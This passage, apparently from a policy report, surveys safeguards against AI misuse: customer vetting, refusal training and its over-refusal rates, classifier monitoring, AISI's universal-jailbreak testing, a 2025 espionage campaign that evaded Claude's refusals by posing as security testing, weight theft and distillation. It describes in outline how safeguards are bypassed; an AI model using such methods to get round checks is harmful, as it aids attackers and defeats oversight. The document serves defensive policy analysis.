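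Suppliers of synthetic DNA are a closer comparison for biology. Those that screen orders check whether the customer is a genuine laboratory and whether the requested sequence resembles that of a dangerous organism. Microsoft wants both checks strengthened. Screening AI requests is harder, because a DNA supplier can compare an order with a list of known sequences, but an AI company can't use a list to tell whether someone has permission to attack a network. A customer refused by one DNA supplier or AI company can also try another, so Microsoft wants governments to agree on minimum checks, record-keeping and ways to share warnings.

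Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argues that checks by cloud companies would also add some protection against misuse of open-weight models, as The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports. The largest of these models need more computing power than most people own, so many users must rent it. A group with its own machines, or with a supplier in a country that doesn't require the checks, would escape them.

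Microsoft sells cloud computing and already runs such checks on its AI platform, so a legal duty to run them would cost it less than it would cost smaller rivals. Microsoft suggests that large providers share their tools with small ones. Smith wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027, but KBY Technologies cites reports that President Trump would probably veto it.

### Privacy, exclusion and power

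Identity checks require honest people to hand over passports, photographs and details of their work. Geudens, in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, argues that mandatory checks create collections of data that attract thieves. He cites a Belgian case in which thieves took personal data on about 1.2 million people through a company that served municipal recycling centres. No AI company was involved, but the case illustrates the risk of storing more data than a check requires. Records of security work are also sensitive because they may describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic is preparing a system that will let eligible organisations keep such data on cloud servers they control.

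The checks also turn away people who should pass. In a hypothetical case, 300,000 defenders and 300 criminals apply. If the reviewers catch 95 percent of the criminals and wrongly refuse 5 percent of the defenders, they admit 15 criminals and reject 15,000 defenders. Stricter standards of proof would keep out more criminals, but they would also exclude defenders, disproportionately small or new ones. Even a skilled consultant can't get Red Team Access if she works alone.

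Project Glasswing deliberately excluded small organisations to prioritise code that millions of people depend on. These organisations still benefit when a member repairs software they use, but they can't search their own systems with the same model. Defense Access is the main remedy so far. Money is another obstacle for volunteers who maintain free software, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help them.

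Foreign defenders also depend on decisions made in Washington. Some have had access since June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a newspaper report that they include NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. But a European team that tests power grids and wants Specialized Access must pass a review that involves the US government. If relations between its government and the US worsened, the team could lose its tools through no fault of its own.

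Developers that choose among applicants also gain power over the security industry. A security company that gets a strong model early can use it to build better products than its rivals. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from the customers they admit, and Reddie points out that such companies have to protect national security while competing for business, two aims that can conflict. A developer might admit a large customer with poor security, or keep out a firm that competes with its own security products. The published rules give outsiders no way to check whether this has happened.

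Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body that brings together companies and governments might eventually be best suited to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals from rejected applicants, who currently can only reapply to the company that refused them.

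## Blocking and detecting misuse of a hosted model

Identity checks apply only to the few customers who ask for the riskiest abilities, and some dishonest ones will pass. Everyone else can use a hosted model without proving anything about their work, so the developer also has to control what people do with it. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* sorts the five practices in current use into three levels. The first is the model, where developers filter the training data and do further training, which includes teaching the model to refuse. The second is the service around the model, where they monitor use and set access rules. The third is the release decision, where they use tests to decide how to release the model and which safeguards it needs.

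The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which want to show that their products are safe to sell.

### From a refusal to a ban

Refusal training stops people who ask openly for harmful help, but it can also make a model refuse harmless requests that look similar. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the older GPT-5.4 responded safely to 96.1 percent of test prompts about severe biological misuse but refused about 30 percent of harmless biology prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only about 1 percent of the harmless prompts but responded safely to slightly fewer of the severe ones, 94.3 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra responded safely to 99.8 percent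 of the severe prompts and refused about 2 percent of the harmless ones.

SecureBio's test of the same model gave a lower figure, which shows that refusal rates depend a lot on who writes the questions. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio may disagree with OpenAI about which requests a model should refuse, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless.

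The next layer consists of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. OpenAI scans every conversation in two stages. A fast classifier checks only whether the subject is hacking, biology or chemistry. If it is, a slower model checks the answer against OpenAI's policy and blocks it when the risk is too high. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors activity inside the main model as it writes. If it detects signs that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text until a separate check clears it.

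On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases and 80.6 percent of the hacking ones. Hacking is probably harder because so much of it is also ordinary security work. Anthropic trains its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to sort requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station;
- high-risk work that professionals also do, such as authorised break-ins;
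- lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find;
- harmless work, such as debugging.

Anthropic aimed to block all requests in the first two groups. It also blocks many in the third and a few in the fourth, to leave a "safety margin" around the dangerous requests. A wider margin catches more attackers but also frustrates more programmers.

Account monitoring looks for patterns that no single message reveals. A hundred attempts to combine software flaws into a working attack are much stronger evidence of misuse than one question about a flaw. When an account passes a set risk level, OpenAI's systems may examine it more closely, and in some cases an employee reviews it. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, make the model stricter for that user, suggest applying for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026),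 the company introduced stricter refusals with Astra for accounts it considers higher risk and gave the monitoring system more context on them.

Many people reach a model through another company's app, so the model's developer may see thousands of users as one customer. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each user's requests, so it can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) suggests that classifiers and user monitoring may also be relevant to companies that build on these models.

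### Why imperfect layers can still stop an attack

OpenAI is more concerned about sustained help than about a single bad answer. Someone making a biological weapon would probably need advice repeatedly as things went wrong, and a serious cyberattack takes a model dozens to hundreds of steps. Each request or step gives the safeguards another chance to detect the misuse.

Suppose a monitor misses 19.4 percent of hacking requests, as OpenAI's did on the hard test cases, and an attack involves five requests that it ought to catch. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all five is tiny:

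0.194⁵ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 percent

The assumption of independence fails when an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, which works on many different prohibited requests. The jailbreak that got the first request through will probably get the other four through too. This is why developers and testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI also trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that one trick is less likely to defeat both.

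OpenAI's own tests show how much the second layer can add. The company used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With the blocking system off, the best jailbreak found let the model complete 83.0 percent of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak, so the model's refusals had contributed almost nothing against it. With blocking on, the success rate was 10 percent, and further repairs reduced it to zero for that jailbreak.

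### How long testers have needed

AISI has tested more of these safeguards than most outside bodies. It poses as an attacker, searches for a universal jailbreak and reports its findings to the developer. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) and the developers' own documents include more recent results.

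| Tester | Model | Misuse tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Two unnamed models released six months apart, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes for the first, over 7 hours for the second |
| AISI | OpenAI's newest chatbot as of May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 | Hacking | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
| US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic staff | Claude Fable 5 | Hacking and other areas | No universal jailbreak in thousands of hours altogether |
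| Four private organisations | GPT-6 Astra | Mainly hacking and biology | No jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria |

The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is progress, but it comes from biology, one of the areas that developers defend best. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the AISI team that carries out these attacks, gives about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that models' general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack, so developers can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences.

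A real attacker would probably need longer than AISI did. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the testers the exact wording of its policies and showed them how its monitor reasoned about each request. AISI also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. But a novice can copy a technique that an expert has published. The 10-minute test was quick because the tester used a weakness that was already public.

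Passing one test is weak evidence that a model would pass a harder one. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried common attacks on four leading models in July. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 withstood all the attacks, yet AISI had broken GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards in every round. The cost of getting past the safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. Timm and colleagues point out that a terrorist whom one model refuses could look for another with weaker safeguards. Better safeguards on one company's model therefore protect the public only from capabilities that less protected models lack.

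The most recent result in the table, for Astra, is harder to judge. SecureBio and the four private organisations tested the model's safeguards against misuse, but OpenAI's card lists no such test by AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. AISI later measured Astra's hacking ability, which is separate from how easily someone can get past its safeguards. AISI has no legal power to demand access and depends on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so a company could decline the test it is most likely to fail.

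### Why a repair doesn't last

When a tester reports a jailbreak, the developer usually trains its filters to recognise that technique. After the reported bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. OpenAI responded in the same way to the jailbreaks that AISI reported in GPT-5.6. AISI still expects more testing to find similar jailbreaks, because an attacker can vary a technique until the filter no longer recognises it.

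Safeguards also need more work when new models are released. OpenAI's classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity work only on the model they were trained on, because the patterns differ between models. Refusals can also get worse, as they did slightly on severe biological prompts between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Competitors' new models can change what a developer wants to block. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, so every time a competitor's model improves, Anthropic would rather allow some searches it had good reason to block before.

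A developer therefore needs a permanent testing programme. Before each release, its testers rerun every known jailbreak to check that old weaknesses haven't returned, then look for new ones through automated attacks and manual testing. When OpenAI did this for Astra, the earlier jailbreaks it retried no longer produced working attacks, but the search found new ones that it had to fix. After release, the developer needs people on duty to deal with whatever outsiders discover. OpenAI runs a 24-hour response team, and Anthropic invites security researchers to use the bug-reporting service HackerOne to report jailbreaks that get its models to help with hacking.

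The team also has to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 on which each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak scores higher if it adds more to what an attacker can do with existing tools, works on more kinds of task, needs less effort to turn into an attack, or is easier to find. Anthropic illustrates the first factor with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw when it became public in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. A jailbreak that let a model find it today would score zero, because every security scanner detects it.

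Comparing jailbreaks with existing tools is sensible, but it requires current knowledge of what competitors' models can do. A company that overestimated those models could give a dangerous jailbreak a score of zero, which ends the scoring under the draft. Staff can raise a score if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

Repairs also inconvenience legitimate users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* quotes Anthropic as admitting that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. A testing programme should therefore include harmless requests, because counting only successful attacks would push a company towards blocking more and more.

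### A hypothetical search for 100 people among 100 million

Account monitoring has a statistical problem that better engineering can reduce but not remove. In a hypothetical example, a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are malicious. Its detector catches 99 percent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

Malicious users flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99

Other users flagged: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

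The detector flags about 100,000 people, and roughly one in a thousand of them is malicious. It rarely misclassifies a user, but harmless users outnumber malicious ones by a million to one, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

If the company banned everyone on the list, it would ban about a thousand innocent people for every malicious one. Reviewing each account for ten minutes would take nearly 17,000 hours, more than eight full-time employees work in a year, and an attacker could finish long before a reviewer reached their account.

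A second check on the flagged accounts would help. Suppose it keeps 95 percent of the malicious users and only 1 percent of the others. That leaves about 94 malicious people and 1,000 innocent ones, so about one in twelve is malicious, and employees can review the whole list in under 200 hours. However, five more malicious users escape. The second check also has to use different evidence from the first. If both react to the same alarming vocabulary, the second will flag most of the same virologists and security consultants as the first.

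People who work with viruses or computer security would probably appear on the list far more often than accountants, and reviewers might read their unpublished research or details of a client's unfixed security flaws. Measures that do little harm to an innocent person, such as stricter refusals or an invitation to apply for vetted access, make sense as a first step. An employee would read conversations only after the second check, and the company would ban someone only on strong evidence and allow an appeal. OpenAI's responses partly follow this pattern, and OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool".

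Real detectors may well do worse than this one. If a detector caught malicious users at the rate OpenAI's monitor caught hard hacking cases, 19 of the 100 would escape the first check.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic found in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its programming agent. It attributed the activity, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese government. Anthropic described the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for a handful of important decisions.

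The attackers got past Claude's refusals by making individual requests look like ordinary security testing. Anthropic detected them from the pattern across accounts, but by then they had broken into a small number of their targets. Anthropic spent another ten days working out the full extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers, expanded its detection of this kind of activity and began developing ways to spot autonomous attacks earlier.

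Almost all of this comes from Anthropic itself, and a company can describe only the campaigns it has noticed. Still, the case is good evidence that account monitoring can catch misuse that refusals don't stop. It also shows the main weakness of monitoring, which is that some bad behaviour usually has to accumulate before a pattern appears. An AI agent working at machine speed can do a lot of damage in that time.

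### Passing on warnings

A ban protects only the company that imposes it, because the attacker can open an account elsewhere and the next company will have to discover the same behaviour from scratch. Warning other developers could help them detect it sooner, while warning governments and victims can lead to arrests or to repairs that no AI company could carry out.

Companies can share details about a jailbreak more easily than details about a person, because a jailbreak report needn't contain anyone's private conversations. But they need a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic drafted its severity scale with partners from Project Glasswing, partly so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. OpenAI is working with industry partners on a common rating system. Until companies agree on one, a government that receives reports of "serious"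 jailbreaks from two developers can't tell whether they mean the same level of severity.

Sharing the names of suspects is riskier. If the hypothetical service above passed its first list to every competitor, 100,000 people, nearly all of them innocent, might lose access to several services at once. A company could instead share only the cases its employees had confirmed, with enough evidence for the recipient to check them. That would be slower, but the recipient would get far fewer false accusations.

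### Launching with a broad filter or waiting for a better one

When a new model's filters aren't precise enough, a developer can either release it with filters that block too much or delay the release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and spent several weeks rewriting the rules to allow more harmless uses. Anthropic said that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Biologists had a less useful model in the meantime, but other users didn't have to wait.

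Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 until its misuse filters improved. A broad filter can reasonably replace a precise one only if it reliably catches dangerous requests. If attackers can get past it, widening it further mostly hurts honest users, and each successful bypass gives an attacker more as models become more capable.

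The pause gives Anthropic time to test its filters before millions of people have access to a stronger model, but it doesn't bind any other developer.

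## Preventing theft and copying of a model

Identity checks, filters and account monitoring protect a hosted model only while nobody else has a copy of it. A rogue actor with enough chips can steal the weights and run them, or can distil the model by training another one on answers the developer sells.

A rogue actor who steals a model avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

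### How developers protect the weights

RAND researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including hacking, bribery and armed break-ins. Developers need several kinds of defence, because strong protection against hackers does not stop a bribed employee.

A developer can start by reducing the number of people with access to a model's weights. Most researchers need to run the model or test changes to it, but few need the file that contains the weights. The developer can require staff to work through software that carries out their requests and returns only the results. Copying the file then requires special permission, ideally with a second employee's approval. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

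Isolated storage means keeping the weights on a few guarded machines and tracking every copy. One forgotten copy on an ordinary server can make all the other precautions useless. A developer can't completely isolate a model that customers use over the internet, but it can keep unreleased models and spare copies on machines with no outside connection.

Limits on outgoing data work because the weights are enormous and a model's answers are short. In a hypothetical case, the weights take up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy them in under four and a half hours. If the hardware allowed only one megabit per second, copying would take about half a year:

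(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 185 days

A busy service needs a faster connection than that. A service that writes a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, has to send 32 megabits per second, and a thief who could use the whole connection would finish copying the model in under six days. The experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them very effective and easy to work with, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

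Vetting is the main protection against bad hires, but an employee's loyalties or circumstances can change after hiring. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a researcher who visits an adversarial country and faces pressure from officials to reveal secrets before leaving. They want the law to allow more thorough background checks, and they want governments to share information about dismissed employees who pose a high security risk. If that information is wrong, it could end someone's career, so the person would need a way to contest it.

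Two early leaks happened after developers had given outsiders copies of their models, so vetting the developers' own staff wouldn't have prevented them. Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and somebody posted it online. In January 2024 Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts the defences into five security levels (SLs) according to the attackers they should stop. Each level includes all the defences of the levels below it.

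| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the defences it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Software that makes copying harder, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
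| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks, supervision of everyone who enters |

The higher levels also require more independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. SL3 has two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

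Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, partly because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist. The requirements for SL4 and SL5 are informed guesses, because RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. At the extremes, some thought SL3's defences would stop everyone, and others thought nothing would significantly hinder the most capable states.

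### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) includes Anthropic's reply that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

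Anthropic had already conceded much of this. In its August risk report, it put sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. The remaining disagreement is about whether the companies fully meet SL3, the level that matters most for keeping weights from terrorists. SL3 should stop insiders, so Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated ones is a significant gap. The size of the gap depends on whom the company counts as sophisticated. If the term covers any skilled engineer with broad permissions, the exclusion applies to many of the people best placed to take the weights.

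*Closing the AI Security Gap* also places the leading companies at roughly SL3. It cites a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. There is no public evidence that the hacker took any weights, but that is only partly reassuring, because state hackers often remain undetected for years.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 published company policies that promise to protect model weights. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised to protect later models against theft by states, but *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* expressed doubt that it was on track. Stronger security slows development because it requires isolating systems and restricting employees' access. A company that strengthens its security when others don't may fall behind, while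 much of the benefit goes to the public. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, therefore thinks governments should require companies to do more.

Some of the work of securing a model takes years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls for reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which companies have to plan well in advance. A company that builds a data centre now without these requirements may find them very hard to add later.

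### The case for concentrating on terrorists and insiders

Hendrycks and colleagues consider security that could keep out a superpower implausible, and would settle for stopping terrorists and ideological insiders. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other employees would struggle to get a security clearance. If companies removed these people, the remaining staff would still have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect such measures to increase the risk of escalation between great powers that already threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

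The lower target is much closer to SL3, so companies could reach it sooner. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who helped develop RAND's levels, is more ambitious and proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

Concentrating on terrorists makes most sense if a state that steals a model keeps it secure. A state usually has good reasons to, because a secret model gives it an advantage over its rivals that a public one wouldn't, and terrorists could use a public one against it. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the American programme that helped secure Russia's enriched uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse. Even rivals didn't want that material to end up with unknown buyers.

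But governments also lose secrets. Hacking tools from both America's National Security Agency (NSA) and its Central Intelligence Agency became public in 2017. The WannaCry attack that year, which the US government attributed to North Korea, used one of the NSA's tools and infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

A state might also share a model it has stolen. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China has embraced open-weight models. Publishing the stolen file would expose the theft, but a government could quietly give it to a domestic developer. The developer could then train its own model on the stolen model's answers and publish that, with less risk that anyone would recognise the source.

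Pariah states are also a problem for the argument, because Hendrycks and colleagues count them as rogue actors. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million of its military budget on cyber operations. Security designed only to protect against terrorists and insiders probably wouldn't stop North Korea.

Theft by a state could be disastrous even if the state kept the weights to itself. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) writes that his main fear is an authoritarian government that has stronger models than America's and could use them for military dominance or repression.

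Stopping terrorists and insiders is therefore a sensible first goal, but developers should go further. RAND likewise advises companies to master one security level before investing heavily in the next, while starting early on measures that take years to put in place.

SL3 will also become harder to maintain. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. If a criminal group can rent a model that takes over corporate networks, defences that stopped such groups in 2024 may no longer be enough. Developers will have to reassess what SL3 requires as models, including their own, get better at hacking.

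### How small yearly risks add up

In a hypothetical case, a company has a 5 percent chance each year of losing its most dangerous weights. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is about 40 percent:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If five organisations hold equally dangerous weights, and each has the same independent risk, the chance rises to about 92 percent:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

A state that steals a model makes a public leak more likely, even if it means to keep the model secret, because the model can then leak from one more place.

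The assumption of independence leaves out weaknesses that organisations share. All five might use the same cloud provider or security software. If one failure always exposed all of them, the chance of a leak would fall back to 40 percent, but each leak would release five models. The real risk probably lies somewhere between this case and full independence.

Assuming independence also leaves out attackers' ability to choose their targets. If four of the five organisations cut their yearly risk to 1 percent and the fifth stays at 5 percent, the chance of a leak over ten years is still about 60 percent. It would be higher if attackers who gave up on the other four turned to the fifth. Assuming a constant yearly risk is another simplification. If better hacking tools doubled a single holder's yearly risk to 10 percent, its chance of a leak over ten years would be 65 percent.

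A leak does most of its damage in a model's first few months, because open-weight models currently match the best closed ones at hacking after four to seven months. If each holder has a 5 percent chance of a leak per year, the chance of a leak within five months is about 2 percent for one holder and 10 percent for five. But developers keep replacing their best models, and every new one needs the same protection, so the ten-year figure for leaks is a better guide to the chance that some model leaks while it is still ahead.

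### How distillation copies a model

A company can lose its lead even if nobody steals its model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that training methods are spread across code, messages and people's memories, and that an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. A rival that learns these methods still has to do the training itself, though distillation can save it much of that work.

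The copier sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. If the answers include written-out reasoning, the student can also learn how to reach them. The copier can also use the teacher to write practice tasks for the student, or to grade the student's work so that the copier can reward good answers during training.

The student may lack the teacher's safeguards because it learns only from the examples it gets. If a copier collects millions of answers about programming and discards every refusal, the student learns to program but gets no practice in refusing. The teacher's outer filters and account monitoring don't transfer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) concludes that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain safeguards. But a responsible copier could keep the refusals or add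 its own safety training.

Filters on a teacher model can't keep everything useful to an attacker out of a student model trained on its outputs, because programming and using software tools are ordinary skills that also help with hacking.

Developers detect distillation mainly from patterns across accounts. One request for a careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing are further clues. A large legitimate customer running automated product tests can also send repetitive requests, so a developer needs several kinds of evidence before it accuses anyone.

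### Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted | Evidence Anthropic describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | Account data that led to particular researchers |
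| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, image understanding | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Account and network data, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign to copy its models before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Copiers can therefore target a new frontier model almost as soon as it is released.

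The evidence comes from Anthropic, a competitor that also campaigns for export controls on chips. Anthropic reports that other companies saw some of the same activity, but its post includes no response from the three developers. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation within a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate, but it accuses the three companies of using false accounts, breaking its terms of service and evading its ban on sales to China.

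It is harder to say how much the copying helped. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, DeepSeek collected 300 million tokens and MiniMax 26 billion. *Deep Ignorance* trained each of its small research models on 550 billion. DeepSeek could hardly have given a model most of its knowledge with so little text, but it could have improved particular skills late in training, when a few good examples can matter a lot. Anthropic claims that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Judging by volume alone, that claim is more plausible for MiniMax than for DeepSeek.

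Anthropic has since built systems to detect distillation and has shared technical clues with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for customers. People trying to copy the model will adapt to each of these measures, much as jailbreak writers adapt to new filters.

### The American and Chinese governments respond

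In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that six China-based companies had distilled the American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the warning. It gives Anthropic's accusations official support, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own records. That month Anthropic reported further attempts by Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

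Anthropic (2026) found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos in the threat report that described these attempts. But a copier doesn't have to use a model directly. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers buying conversations from third parties much harder to stop. For example, an app company with thousands of real users could sell their conversations with Claude, and Anthropic would see only normal traffic. A contract could forbid the sale, but Anthropic would have to discover the breach and then enforce the contract, possibly in another country.

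China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. American officials had reportedly considered banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, a measure that Amodei opposes. Such a ban might reduce the copiers' income, but it wouldn't remove a distilled model from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because copying on a large scale requires advanced chips. But Anthropic also says that copying costs a fraction of what independent development does. A company can therefore gain more capability from the same chips by copying, and a chip limit that would stop it from developing a capability independently might not stop it from copying one.

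## Tracking advanced chips and rented computing power

Training, copying and running a model all take chips, and governments can control chips more easily than weights or research ideas because nobody can email or copy a chip. Few companies can make the best ones. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that puts American production in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 from China's Huawei. Training a frontier model also takes so many chips that a buyer has trouble hiding them.

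### Licences, registers and inspections

An export licence lets officials examine a sale before it happens. Under the American rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, a company applying to export advanced AI chips must submit a purchase order and state the shipment's total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed. Officials generally approve no more than the quantity on the order. They can spot a suspicious buyer or an order too large for the buyer's business, but they can't tell from a licence what happens to the chips after delivery.

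A register of chip owners would cover resales. Hendrycks and colleagues want licences to identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Sellers with a good record could skip some paperwork if they reported every resale or move. Officials would also check that chips declared obsolete had gone out of use, because an owner could otherwise write them off and sell them.

Someone then has to compare the register with the chips in the building. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is a good reason to investigate, though it doesn't show where the chips went.

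Inspectors who announce their visits give smugglers time to borrow chips or hide them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises a bill before Congress for mentioning only "periodic" audits, because audits need to be random or at very short notice. Between visits, cameras that reveal tampering could show whether the chips were still there. Satellite images can expose an undeclared data centre, but not a few servers in an office.

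### How signal delay shows where a chip is

A chip could also prove its own location. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark is

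d = 300 × t ÷ 2 = 150t kilometres

A reply to Singapore in 4 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 600 kilometres of the city. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Landmarks in several cities narrow the area further.

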